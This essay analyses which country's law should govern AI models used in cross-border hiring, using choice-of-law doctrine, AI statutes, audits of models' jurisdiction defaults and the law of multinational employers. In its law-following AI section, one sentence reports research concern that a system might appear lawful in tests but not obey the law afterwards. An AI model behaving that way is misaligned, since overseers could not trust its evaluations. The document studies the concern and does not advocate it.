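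Incompatible rules can also present a false conflict. The Chicago and Johannesburg rules may require incompatible rankings, but in an ordinary case neither country has an interest in who gets a job in the other. Justice Souter added to the confusion in *Hartford Fire* by using "true conflict" to mean something closer to the impossibility of complying with both laws.

The permitted-outputs test shows what an employer can do, and interest analysis identifies the state whose policy is undermined if the employer does it. In the salary example, that state is State B, because its legislature meant to leave employers free to ask.

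Currie's method is better at identifying true conflicts than at resolving them, and American states have adopted different tie-breakers. According to the American Law Institute, California applies the law of the state whose interests would suffer more if its law were not chosen, and New York adds a territorial rule. Other states use the Restatement (Second) of 1971, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the issue. Under § 145, courts in injury cases should consider where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship was centred.

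Section 6 then gives the principles for weighing these contacts. The seven factors in *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement* are:

- the needs of the interstate and international systems
- the policies of the court's own state
- the policies and relative interests of other interested states
- the parties' justified expectations
- the basic policies of the field of law
- certainty, predictability and uniformity
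- ease of finding and applying the law

The list does not rank these factors, and a court has to weigh them in each case. The American Law Institute concedes that this made results harder to predict. Its 2022 draft returns to more definite rules, based on how courts have decided groups of similar cases.

### Splitting a case by issue

A court can apply different laws to different issues in the same case, a technique called *dépeçage*. It might use one state's law to decide whether an employer acted wrongly and another's to decide how much the employer has to pay. Rome I also lets the parties choose a law for only part of their contract.

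This suits a general model because a single request often combines several tasks. A recruiter might ask it to rank applicants for a job in Johannesburg, draft a rejection letter to someone in Chicago and estimate a salary in London. The model should not assign the whole conversation to one country.

But splitting can produce a combination that no legislature intended. The American Law Institute warns against separating rules that are closely connected in purpose, or taking a rule without another that the same state adopted to balance it. For example, if a model applied the preference for designated groups in South Africa's employment equity law but not that law's exclusion of quotas, it would follow neither South African nor American policy. A local instruction for a model should therefore include each rule's exceptions and safeguards.

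### Regulators and the reach of AI statutes

These doctrines mainly settle private lawsuits, where the court needs a single answer for each issue. Rome I and Rome II both exclude administrative matters. A regulator normally asks whether its own statute covers the company, rather than which country's law is most appropriate, and a regulator elsewhere may ask the same about its own statute. In the American Law Institute's terms, regulation has rules of scope but usually no rule of priority, so several statutes can bind a company at the same time.

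The EU's AI Act, for example, can apply to companies outside the EU. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A company in Texas can thus fall under the Act without an office or server in Europe. The Act also lets the EU and its member states adopt laws that protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, so companies have to check national law as well.

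Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines its reach partly by the opportunity at stake. From January 1, 2027, it covers important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Its definition of "consumer" includes any individual whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a person doing business there, even if the individual lives elsewhere.

A deployer covered by the bill must tell people that it uses automated technology in such a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for human review, which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The bill leaves the standard of fairness to existing discrimination law, and complying with the bill is no defence under other laws.

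The bill also excludes some general models from its definition of automated decision-making technology. A system that answers questions or generates content in natural language is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them. A provider that sells the same model as a screening tool loses this exclusion.

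### A Texas employer, a Berlin applicant and a job in Colorado

Suppose a company based in Texas advertises a remote job on the team at its Denver office. It screens applicants with a general model that runs on servers in Ireland. A woman who lives in Berlin applies, the model ranks her low, and a recruiter in Texas rejects her. She believes she was rejected because of her sex and sues in Germany. Assume the German court has jurisdiction.

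The court first has to classify her claim. There was never an employment contract, and Rome I excludes obligations that arise from dealings before a contract. Article 12 of Rome II covers these and applies the law that would have governed the contract if the parties had made one. A court could instead treat a discriminatory rejection as an ordinary wrong under Article 4 and apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. If it saw the claim as a violation of personality rights, Rome II would not apply, and the court would use Germany's own choice-of-law rules. Article 12 seems the best fit because her complaint is about how the employer handled the dealings before a contract.

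On that view, the court has to apply Article 8 of Rome I to the contract she would have had. The answer depends on where she would have worked, which the word "remote" doesn't settle. If she would have worked from home in Berlin, her habitual place of work would have been Germany and German law would normally govern, but Colorado law would normally govern if the job required her to move there and work from home. A clause choosing Texas law in the company's standard contract should not remove the mandatory protections of either place. The company's location could matter more if she planned to travel constantly and had no habitual place of work.

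The servers' location in Ireland does not affect this analysis, because neither Article 8 of Rome I nor Article 4 of Rome II uses the place where a computer runs as a connecting factor. It may matter for data protection, which the AI Act leaves to separate legislation.

If the connecting factor points to Colorado law, the German court must still decide whether any German discrimination rule is an overriding mandatory rule and whether it covers a job abroad. The public policy exception would apply only in an extreme case, such as a foreign law that allowed employers to exclude women altogether. Somewhat lower compensation would hardly justify using it.

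An American court that follows the Restatement (Second) would weigh the contacts differently. The recruiter acted in Texas, the applicant lives in Berlin, and the relationship would have centred on Denver or on her home. The injury could have occurred in Berlin, where she learned of the rejection, or in Colorado, where she lost an opportunity. Judges could reasonably disagree about the result.

Regulators would not wait for a court to decide which country's law applies. Colorado's statute probably covers the decision if the job was in Colorado, since the company does business there and the statute refers to "any individual". But its definition also mentions job applicants who are Colorado residents, and a defence lawyer could argue that this excludes other applicants. It's also less clear that the opportunity was "in Colorado" if the applicant would have stayed in Berlin.

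Whether the AI Act covers the Texas company depends on where it used the model's output. The recruiter read the ranking in Texas, which suggests the company used the output there. But the ranking decided whether someone in Berlin would get work she might have done there, and the Act also lists affected persons located in the EU among those it applies to. The case for coverage would be much stronger if a manager in a German branch had helped to choose. The company has some time to find out, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

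The company can handle most of this without identifying a single governing law. A ranking that gives no weight to sex probably satisfies all the discrimination laws involved, unless one of them requires a preference. The company can also send the notices that Colorado requires, whether or not the AI Act covers it. Under Rome II, the governing law determines who is liable, how much compensation is due, how long the applicant has to sue and, in part, who has to prove what. A model doesn't need to settle these questions to rank applicants, but it does to give a rejected applicant legal advice.

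### Legal alignment and law-following AI

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys researchers' recent proposals to use law to decide how AI systems should behave. It argues that legal rules made by democratic institutions have a public legitimacy that company-written policies lack. One way to use those rules is to design a system to follow the law that would bind a human doing the same task, even if it does not bind the system itself. The paper presents legal compliance as a minimum standard that other methods should supplement.

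They also recognise that such a system has to follow a particular country's law. The possibilities they list include the country where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, deployer, user or affected people are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these, and recommend drawing on established conflict-of-laws principles. They discuss technical ways to detect the relevant jurisdiction and call for tests of whether systems can identify it accurately.

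The survey doesn't rank these locations, but existing law partly does for jobs and consumer services. European rules give little weight to where the servers are and a great deal to where an employee works. For consumer contracts, Rome I normally applies the law of the consumer's home country if the business operates there or directs its activities there. In both cases, legislators deliberately favoured the weaker party.

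In a related proposal, Cullen O'Keefe and others say developers should design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) to refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve want them. O'Keefe and his co-authors call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They consider law a more objective and democratic standard than values that developers select.

Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that treating law as a stable stand-in for society's values ignores legal pluralism and "the potential for conflicting legal regimes". Laws can also lag behind social change and reflect the biases of dominant groups. She grants that O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge several of these weaknesses. Most of her paper concerns a different problem, that a system might learn to appear lawful in tests without reliably obeying the law afterwards.

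The objection is right that an instruction to obey the law is incomplete until it specifies whose law, and a system that refused everything illegal anywhere would be of little use. But conflict-of-laws doctrine exists to determine which law applies, and the argument from democratic legitimacy can help to choose. The Texas legislature has a good claim to regulate workplaces in Texas but a weak one to regulate a home office in Berlin, whose occupant cannot vote in Texas. Legitimacy therefore favours the law of the place where people live with the consequences. It does not settle cases where two legislatures both have a good claim, so the objection still holds for those.

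### What a model can take from the doctrine

A court decides which country's law applies after the event, with evidence and argument from both sides, whereas a model has to produce its ranking before anyone has sued, often knowing only what is in the prompt. Some parts of choice-of-law doctrine work better than others under these conditions.

A company can start, as a court does, by asking about scope, meaning whether a country's rules cover a given use at all. This can eliminate most countries' rules before anyone compares them, but the company needs to take more care than a court would. The American Law Institute lets courts presume that another state's law has a broad scope because the later choice of a single law will usually correct any mistake. A company facing several regulators has no such later step. If it wrongly assumes that a statute covers it, it takes on duties it never had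 and may apply a foreign fairness rule to people the rule was never meant to govern.

Fixed connecting factors also transfer well, because they are simple enough to write into an instruction. A provider can tell deployers that hiring tasks normally follow the law of the place of work, and that some consumer services follow the law of the customer's home country. A deployer's choice of law deserves less weight. If an employer tells a model to use Texas law for a job in Berlin, the instruction is good evidence of what the employer wants, but under Article 8 it could not deprive an employee of German protections.

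*Nikiforidis* suggests that a model needn't obey the rule of a country with only a distant connection to the task, but can mention the rule where it has practical consequences. For example, an employer in Germany may want to know that its parent company could face a penalty abroad, even though German law governs the hiring decision.

The discretionary parts are harder to use. Courts can depart from an ordinary connecting factor when a case is manifestly closer to another country, and American judges can weigh seven unranked factors. Linna and Linna doubt that AI systems can reliably interpret even basic connecting factors such as habitual residence, because these depend on context. They think dividing the work among several AI agents would not solve this, since each agent would still have to interpret the facts. They did not test any system. But even a very capable model cannot weigh facts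 that nobody has given it. It would be safer to use the fixed rule and send unusual cases to a person.

The public policy exception is the hardest choice-of-law rule to apply to a model, because it protects the basic values of the country whose court is hearing the case, and a model has no such country. A provider may have good ethical reasons to refuse to carry out a discriminatory law, but it should present the refusal as its own policy, not as a legal conclusion. Courts set aside foreign law only in exceptional cases, and their restraint is still a useful example for providers.

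A deployer can't settle on one law for each issue the way a court does. If no output satisfies every rule that covers the task, the deployer has to decide which rule has priority, but that choice won't protect it from the regulator whose rule it breaks. For the Berlin applicant, the first step is to find out where she would have done the job. The employer would have to supply this before the model ranked anyone, because neither her CV nor the location of the servers would show it.

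## Finding out which jurisdiction a request belongs to

Even a clear rule, such as applying the law of the place of work, gives the wrong result if the model is wrong about the place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated tax advice that had applied US rules, and a guide to British employment disputes which warns that chatbots import another country's law and miss tribunal deadlines. These answers can be fluent and even accurate about some other country, so a reader who doesn't know the local rules has little reason to doubt them.

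### Signals of location

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could determine the jurisdiction from geolocation data, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements that name one. The language of the request is another possible signal, and users can say which country they mean.

| Signal | What it shows | When it misleads | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | Which language the user finds comfortable | Migrants and international students; languages that several countries share | None beyond the request itself |
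| Network address | Roughly where the device connects to the internet | Travellers; staff whose company routes its traffic through another country | Higher: addresses can identify people, and a series of them reveals their movements |
| Account country | Where the user or company signed up or pays | People who have since moved; companies with one account for several countries | Low, since the provider usually holds it for billing |
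| Deployer's declaration | Where the deployer says the job or customer is | One setting for all offices; an employer that names whichever country suits it | Low, if it gives only the location of the job |
| User's own statement | The place the user has in mind | Users who say where they are when the law depends on where someone else works | Low, since the user decides what to reveal |

Most of these signals locate the user, but a fairness rule often depends on where somebody else works or lives. The Texas recruiter filling the Denver job writes in English, connects from Texas and uses a Texas account. These signals all fit Texas, which is the wrong jurisdiction if Colorado law governs the job. Their agreement is weak evidence of which law applies because they all describe the recruiter.

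For hiring, the deployer's declaration is the best signal of jurisdiction, if the deployer makes a separate one for each vacancy. A company with offices in Chicago and Johannesburg can't use a single setting for both. The declaration should state a fact, such as "the job is in Johannesburg", rather than a legal conclusion, such as "apply South African law", because an employer can easily be mistaken about the law, and anyone can check the job's location against the advertisement. In the United States, the declaration also has to name the state.

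When members of the public ask about their own rights, their own statement of which jurisdiction they are in is usually the best signal. Language is the weakest signal, and relying on it can be unfair. If an employer's AI assistant for staff in Johannesburg gave Mandarin-speaking employees Chinese rules, it would serve them worse because of their language, which is a protected characteristic under South African law.

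A model may also have information from earlier conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new description of how its models should behave has a section on using memories, past conversations and context from tools. Memory can save users from answering the same question twice, but a remembered location goes out of date when the user moves. Users may also not expect an old conversation about a visa to affect the employment advice they get.

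A provider can limit the loss of privacy by collecting only the location the model needs, which is a country or sometimes a state. It can convert a network address into that location and pass on nothing else.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh tested what models do when language is the only one of these signals available. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that pointed to a country. A bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions.

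They gave the prompts to seven models, four from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions. In the first, the researchers added no system prompt (general instructions that accompany a request). In the second, they told the model to be helpful and answer directly and concisely. In the third, they told it to give only its single best answer.

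This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model wrote each response, labelled each one by the country whose framework it mainly used. The labels were the United States, China, another single jurisdiction, several jurisdictions, no particular jurisdiction, and refusal or off-topic.

When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used a US framework, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. The table gives the results by condition.

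| Condition | Developers | English prompts: US framework | Chinese prompts: Chinese framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added system prompt | American | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| No added system prompt | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Helpful and concise | American | 30.0% | 44.6% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| Single answer only | American | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Single answer only | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

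When they weren't forced to give a single answer, the American models compared several countries or stayed general in about 70% of their responses to English prompts. Averaged over all seven models with no added system prompt, the US share for English prompts was about 24%, and forcing roughly tripled it. The Chinese share for Chinese prompts was about 51%, and forcing hardly changed it. A deployer that avoids demanding single answers therefore helps its English-speaking users much more than its Chinese-speaking ones.

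The results are worst for people who live in one country and write in another's language. Across all conditions, the American models used a US framework in only 0.7% of their responses to Chinese prompts. A worker in Chicago who asked them a question in Chinese without mentioning the country would almost never get an answer based on US law.

The effect went in the same direction in all seven models under all three conditions, but its strength varied. With the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 54%.

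A second bilingual coder independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 for the full set of labels and 0.72 for the simpler distinction between responses that used one jurisdiction and those that did not. This disagreement could shift individual percentages by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain the differences between languages, most of which exceed 25 points.

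The audit can't show that language alone causes the pattern, because translation also changes the wording, and companies that serve models online may add hidden instructions. Wang and Suresh suggest that English text on the web comes disproportionately from American contexts and that Chinese legal vocabulary mostly appears alongside mainland institutions, but they did not test this explanation.

The audit also doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. The prompts didn't come from real users in particular countries, so no response had a correct jurisdiction to match. If most people who send such prompts in English are American, a US default is often right. The same label covers a response that opens with "In the United States" and one that cites American agencies without naming the country, although the first is much easier for a reader to correct. The labels don't record whether a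 model asked the user for a location.

Real requests contain more clues than these prompts. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2026 on questions that people had put to chatbots in English. An automated judge looked for answers that defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a country. It found them in 9.1% of cases without web search and 13.1% with it. Many of the questions, such as those about protein in food, hardly depend on jurisdiction, which probably explains part of the difference from Wang and Suresh's figures. Search significantly reduced the problem in only one of the three models.

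### Asking, stating the scope or comparing countries

A model that doesn't know the jurisdiction can ask for it, answer for one country and say so, or compare several. Wang and Suresh recommend asking when an answer depends strongly on local rules. If the model has to answer before it knows the location, they prefer a brief comparison. If it bases its answer on one country, they want it to say so at the beginning.

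A comparison works well for a question about the law if only a few countries are plausible, but it gets long quickly with more. It doesn't work for a shortlist, because the employer needs one ranking. A statement of scope takes the reader a few seconds to read and makes mistakes easier to catch, but nobody may see it in an automated hiring system that passes scores straight to the next stage. For rankings, the deployer should therefore make the place of work a required field and have the system stop if it is blank.

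Questions also burden users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the local legal terms. "Where will this person work?" is a better question than "Which jurisdiction applies?" because users can answer it much more easily, without doing the legal analysis themselves, and their answer directly supplies the connecting factor.

Developers' general policies allow all of this. OpenAI (2025) told its models, in the October version of its Model Spec, to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more emphasis on judgement in situations that instructions don't address. A deployer that wants predictable behaviour can add its own rule.

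### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is that the model should ask which jurisdiction applies when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the model's assumption about the jurisdiction is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong assumption, and *c* is the burden of asking.

This is a special case of a standard idea in decision theory, the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. A model that acts immediately loses *p* × *L* on average. If the answer always reveals the right jurisdiction, the expected loss falls to zero, so the question is worth *p* × *L*. If the answer still leaves a chance *q* of error, the question is worth only (*p* − *q*) × *L*. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) similarly proves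 that, for a robot that can ask one round of questions, asking is the best choice exactly when it reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the loss from asking.

Suppose answering a question costs the user one dollar's worth of time. The other numbers below are also invented.

- A student wants a general explanation of indirect discrimination. There is a 20% chance that the model assumes the wrong country, but the mistake would cost only 2 dollars. The expected loss is 40 cents, so the model should answer.
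- A worker wants to know how long she has to file a discrimination complaint. The chance of a wrong assumption is 25%, and missing the deadline would cost her 8,000 dollars. The expected loss is 2,000 dollars, so the model should ask.
- A recruiter requests a ranking, and the vacancy record gives the place of work as Johannesburg. The record has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a ranking under the wrong law would cost 20,000 dollars. The expected loss is 200 dollars, which seems to justify a question. But if the recruiter would just look at the same record, the answer would be wrong equally often. The question is then worth nothing, and the model should go ahead.

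Stating which jurisdiction an answer assumes can be better than asking when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a manager wants an equal-opportunities statement for a job advertisement, the model has a 10% chance of assuming the wrong jurisdiction, and publishing the wrong statement would cost 20 dollars. Answering without mentioning the assumption loses 2 dollars on average, and asking costs 1 dollar. If the model states its assumption and 90% of users notice a mistake and correct it for 1 dollar, the expected loss is 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.29 dollars. If only half of users notice, the expected loss rises to 1.05 dollars, slightly more than the cost of asking. Newcomers are less likely to notice a mistake, so a model should ask them more often. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) also finds that asking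 first is not always efficient when users can easily correct the result.

Some evidence suggests that the general method works. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, but not on choosing a jurisdiction. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

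*p* is the hardest number to obtain. Wang and Suresh's results suggest that a model can assume a country on very little evidence, so its own estimate of *p* may be far too low. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. A deployer could instead estimate *p* from its own records by checking how often the assumed country was wrong.

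The rule can also leave out the person with the most to lose. The recruiter has to answer the model's question, but much of the harm from a ranking under the wrong law falls on a rejected applicant. If the deployer counts only the recruiter's time and satisfaction, the model will ask too rarely, so *L* has to include the applicant's loss.

### Legal knowledge bases

A model may know the jurisdiction and still get the local law wrong. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) gave three leading models of late 2024 the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked them to summarise a relevant law. Lawyers compared each summary with the law's text and found error rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the wrong subsection, but the major error rates were still 24%, 37% and 46%. Current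 models are much stronger and probably make fewer errors, but the differences between places may well persist.

Within Australia, the models did better on national law than on state law. They made errors in 39% of the cases where they cited the federal Fair Work Act, and in all 32 where they cited the New South Wales tenancy statute. Curran and colleagues suspect that models make more errors about smaller jurisdictions because less text about their laws is available for training.

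Kolt and colleagues propose giving models regularly updated legal knowledge bases, sorted by jurisdiction, to consult while handling a request. The system prompt would include instructions for determining the jurisdiction. For the Johannesburg vacancy, the system would read the place of work, retrieve the South African hiring rules in force that day, and add them to the model's context before it ranked anyone. The provider could then correct a rule by editing an entry, without retraining the model for every country.

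Retrieval doesn't correct a wrong guess about the country. If the system looks up Illinois law for a job in Johannesburg, the model gets accurate text from the wrong law, and the citations may make its answer more convincing. The web-search results in *WildSEEK* are a reason for caution, although a database that requires the system to specify a country should do better than an open search.

Entries also go out of date. Suppose a knowledge base holds 500 rules and 10% of them change each year. If staff check every rule twice a year, a change goes unnoticed for three months on average, so about 12 entries are wrong at any time. Monthly checks would reduce this to about two. Changes tend to cluster. In the second half of 2026, for example, the knowledge base would have needed new entries for the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines and the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act.

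Each entry in the rule database needs the date the rule takes effect, the date someone last checked it and a note of any pending court challenge. Colorado's new statute, for example, should already be in the database in December 2026, but the system should not apply it to a decision made before January 1, 2027. The provider should also keep superseded versions, because an employer defending a rejection made in March needs the rules that were in force then.

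The cost of this upkeep is likely to favour large countries. A provider can spread the expense of checking American law over millions of users, while a small country may have few users to pay for the same work, even though the model's knowledge of that country's law is probably worse. Where the provider doesn't maintain an entry, the system should notify the deployer that it has no current local rules, so that the deployer can supply them or send the case to a local lawyer.

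## How multinational companies handle incompatible rules

Even when a deployer has found the right country's current rules, a second country may claim authority over the same decision. Multinational companies faced this problem long before AI. They usually respond by following one strict standard everywhere, using a separate practice in each country, withdrawing from a country, or challenging one of the rules.

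### The four responses

A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere if doing so satisfies all the others, as charging men and women the same price for insurance does. It then writes one policy and trains its staff once. But people in more permissive countries may have to pay for a rule their own legislature didn't choose. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* points out that the cost of strict European standards falls on consumers worldwide. This approach fails when no rule is the strictest, for example when one country requires a preference that another forbids.

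A company can use a separate practice in each country when it can divide its activity by place, as it can with hiring for jobs in Chicago and Johannesburg. Each practice needs its own lawyers, records and checks. Sharma argues on Völkerrechtsblog that mid-sized firms often have to choose between operating in fewer countries and accepting the legal risk. Separate practices fail if two countries' laws cover the same employee, or if one government objects to what the company does in another country.

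A company can end the conflict by leaving the market, but it loses its revenue there. In March 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected mainland users to its Hong Kong site. Its share of the Chinese search market, then about a third, shrank over the following years, and most people in China used a censored competitor instead.

A company can also try to change a rule by threatening to leave. *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Siemens warned in April 2026 that the company would favour the US and China for investment unless the EU eased its rules on industrial AI. About a billion euros was at stake. Few companies are large enough to make such a threat credible.

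A legal challenge makes most sense when it is unclear how far a rule reaches. A challenge can take years, and the company usually has to obey the rule in the meantime or risk a penalty. Losing can leave the company worse off, because a rule that was open to interpretation now clearly applies.

### The Brussels Effect

Companies often follow a single strict standard everywhere, even where the law doesn't require it. The most important example is the Brussels Effect, named by the law professor Anu Bradford. She argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its rules worldwide without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Companies adapt their products to EU rules because they can't afford to lose European customers, and then find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt similar rules, since they already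 comply.

In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market too large for global companies to abandon.
2. Its institutions are able to write and enforce detailed rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital can leave.
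5. Companies prefer one uniform product or practice to a different one for each market.

Bradford considers the last condition, which she calls non-divisibility, the most useful for explaining why some rules spread and others don't. Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. Companies can't complete a global merger in some countries and not in others. A software company may be unable to separate its European users' data from everyone else's. Even where separation is possible, making several versions may cost too much. Some companies also keep one standard to protect their reputation, because they don't want customers elsewhere to feel less valued than Europeans.

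Some parts of an AI model are hard to divide by country, and others are easy. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model costs $100 million and that writing and testing a set of local instructions and filters costs $200,000. Training a separate model for each of 20 countries would cost $2 billion, while training one model and adding 20 sets of instructions and filters would cost $104 million.

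If Bradford is right, providers will probably apply rules about training worldwide, but follow most rules about particular outputs only where they have to. A provider that has to exclude certain personal data from training in one large market will probably exclude it for everyone. If it has to stop its model asking job applicants about their previous salary, it can limit that change to places where the law requires it. But a rule about outputs may also spread if a country demands more reliability than instructions to the model can provide, because the provider may then have to change the weights for everyone.

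The theory also assumes that rules can be ranked from lax to strict. This is often true of rules on privacy or product safety, but not of the American and South African rules on racial preferences.

The Brussels effect has limits in AI law too. Mulrenan's interviewees see the EU's influence in South Korea, Peru, Vietnam and Brazil, but one of them, the lawyer Sönke Lund, says it is weakest in the United States and China, which develop most of the leading models. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that EU rules spread without democratic participation by the people they affect. This objection is much stronger when a company applies an EU rule on its own than when a parliament votes to copy an EU law, even if the parliament does so partly to keep access to the European market. A model provider that chose one strict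 fairness standard for the world would be applying it without such a vote.

### American discrimination law abroad

American employment law has detailed rules for companies whose home country's discrimination law conflicts with the law of the place where they operate. The rules grew out of a case involving Boureslan, an engineer and naturalised US citizen born in Lebanon. An Aramco subsidiary hired him in Houston in 1979, and he moved to Saudi Arabia a year later at his own request. Aramco dismissed him in 1984, and he sued under Title VII, alleging discrimination based on race, religion and national origin.

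In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), usually called *Aramco*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad. Courts presume that Congress legislates only for US territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise, partly to avoid unintended clashes with other countries' laws. The majority also noted that Title VII did not distinguish American employers from foreign ones, so if it applied abroad, a French company would have to follow it when employing an American in France. The majority added that Congress had included a clause on conflicts with foreign law when it extended the age discrimination statute to workplaces abroad, and that Title VII had no such clause. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the majority had turned a guide to what Congress intended into a demand for an explicit statement.

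Eight months later, Congress explicitly extended Title VII to US citizens working abroad for American or American-controlled employers. Under the U.S. Code (2010), control depends on how interrelated the American and foreign companies' operations are, whether they share management, whether one of them centrally controls labour relations, and whether they have common ownership or financial control. Title VII does not apply to other foreign employers' operations outside the United States.

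The amendment's exception for discrimination that local law requires, which lawyers call the foreign-laws defence, applies if obeying Title VII would "cause" the employer to violate that law. The EEOC's *Employee Rights When Working for Multinational Employers* gives the example of Sarah, an American who is the best candidate for branch manager in a Middle Eastern country whose law forbids women to supervise men. Her employer may refuse to promote her because of that law, but not merely because its customers would prefer a man. An employer also may not send an older worker to a country with a mandatory retirement age to get rid of him.

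The age discrimination statute has an almost identical defence, and the EEOC read the word "cause" in it narrowly in its 1989 guidance. *"Foreign Laws" Exception to the ADEA* (1997), a law review note, reproduces the agency's examples. In one, a country charges employers 50 dollars a year for each worker aged 65 or over, and an American company with ten such workers deducts the fee from their pay. The company has no defence, because the foreign law doesn't specify who ultimately pays, and the company could have paid the 500 dollars itself. In another, a company's charter calls for lower pay from the age of 65. The charter doesn't count as law, even though the company has registered it with the government.

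#### *Mahoney v. RFE/RL*

A dispute in Munich tested whether a contract could count as foreign law. In 1982 RFE/RL, the American non-profit company that runs Radio Free Europe, signed a collective agreement with German unions that required employees to retire at 65. Two years later Congress extended the US age discrimination statute to Americans working abroad, and the company decided that its American staff should be allowed to work past 65.

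German law required the approval of the company's works council, which employees elect. The council refused. Letting only Americans stay would have violated both the retirement clause and another clause against discrimination by nationality. The company appealed to the Munich Labour Court and lost, then failed to persuade the unions to drop the retirement clause. When it dismissed two Americans who had reached 65, they sued in Washington.

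The trial judge ruled for the employees. No German statute required the retirement rule, which was part of a private contract that the company could have ended with six months' notice. If such a contract counted as law, employers could avoid the American statute by putting age limits in their contracts and having a foreign court enforce them.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that judgment in *Mahoney v. RFE/RL, Inc.* (1995). It reasoned that a contract binds people only because the law enforces it, so breaking the collective agreement would have meant breaking German law.

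Wang (2021), in *Mahoney v. RFE/RL*, argues that this reading could let the exception defeat the rule against discrimination. The reasoning does go further than the case required. RFE/RL was hardly evading the American duty, because the retirement clause predated that duty and the company had tried to remove it. A court could have relied on those facts and the Munich judgment without treating every enforceable contract as law.

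The question matters for the Johannesburg office, where an employer may be following its own employment equity plan. The plan resembles the company charter in the EEOC's example because the employer wrote it. But a statute requires the employer to have and implement one, so the case for treating the plan as law seems stronger than in *Mahoney*.

The Munich dispute also shows that, while an employer can have different rules in different countries, applying different rules to different nationalities in the same office may itself be discriminatory. A model that scored American applicants in Johannesburg by a different rule from everyone else would risk the same objection.

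### The 2025 letters to European contractors

Title VII's limits abroad became a diplomatic issue in 2025. In January, President Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which requires federal contractors to certify that they run no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate federal discrimination law. On February 11 the State Department told all US missions to collect such certifications from their suppliers, according to Reuters' *US embassies tell suppliers to comply with Trump ban on diversity policies*.

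*European Companies Wrestle with U.S. Government's Anti-DEI Push* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025), by lawyers at Covington, reports that from March 29 U.S. embassies sent letters to companies in Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain. According to the letters, the U.S. anti-DEI order applied to suppliers "regardless of their nationality and the country in which they operate". Companies had five days to sign or give detailed reasons for refusing.

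The French equality minister, Aurore Bergé, called the letter interference and an attempt to impose a "diktat", according to the Associated Press' *French minister says many firms won't respond to U.S. embassy anti-DEI letter* (2025). She said many companies had told the government they would not reply. Belgian ministers also criticised the letters. The demand also fitted French practice poorly. *US orders French companies to comply with Trump's diversity ban* explains that French law restricts data collection, so French programmes tend to focus on gender and social background, while American ones track race and ethnicity.

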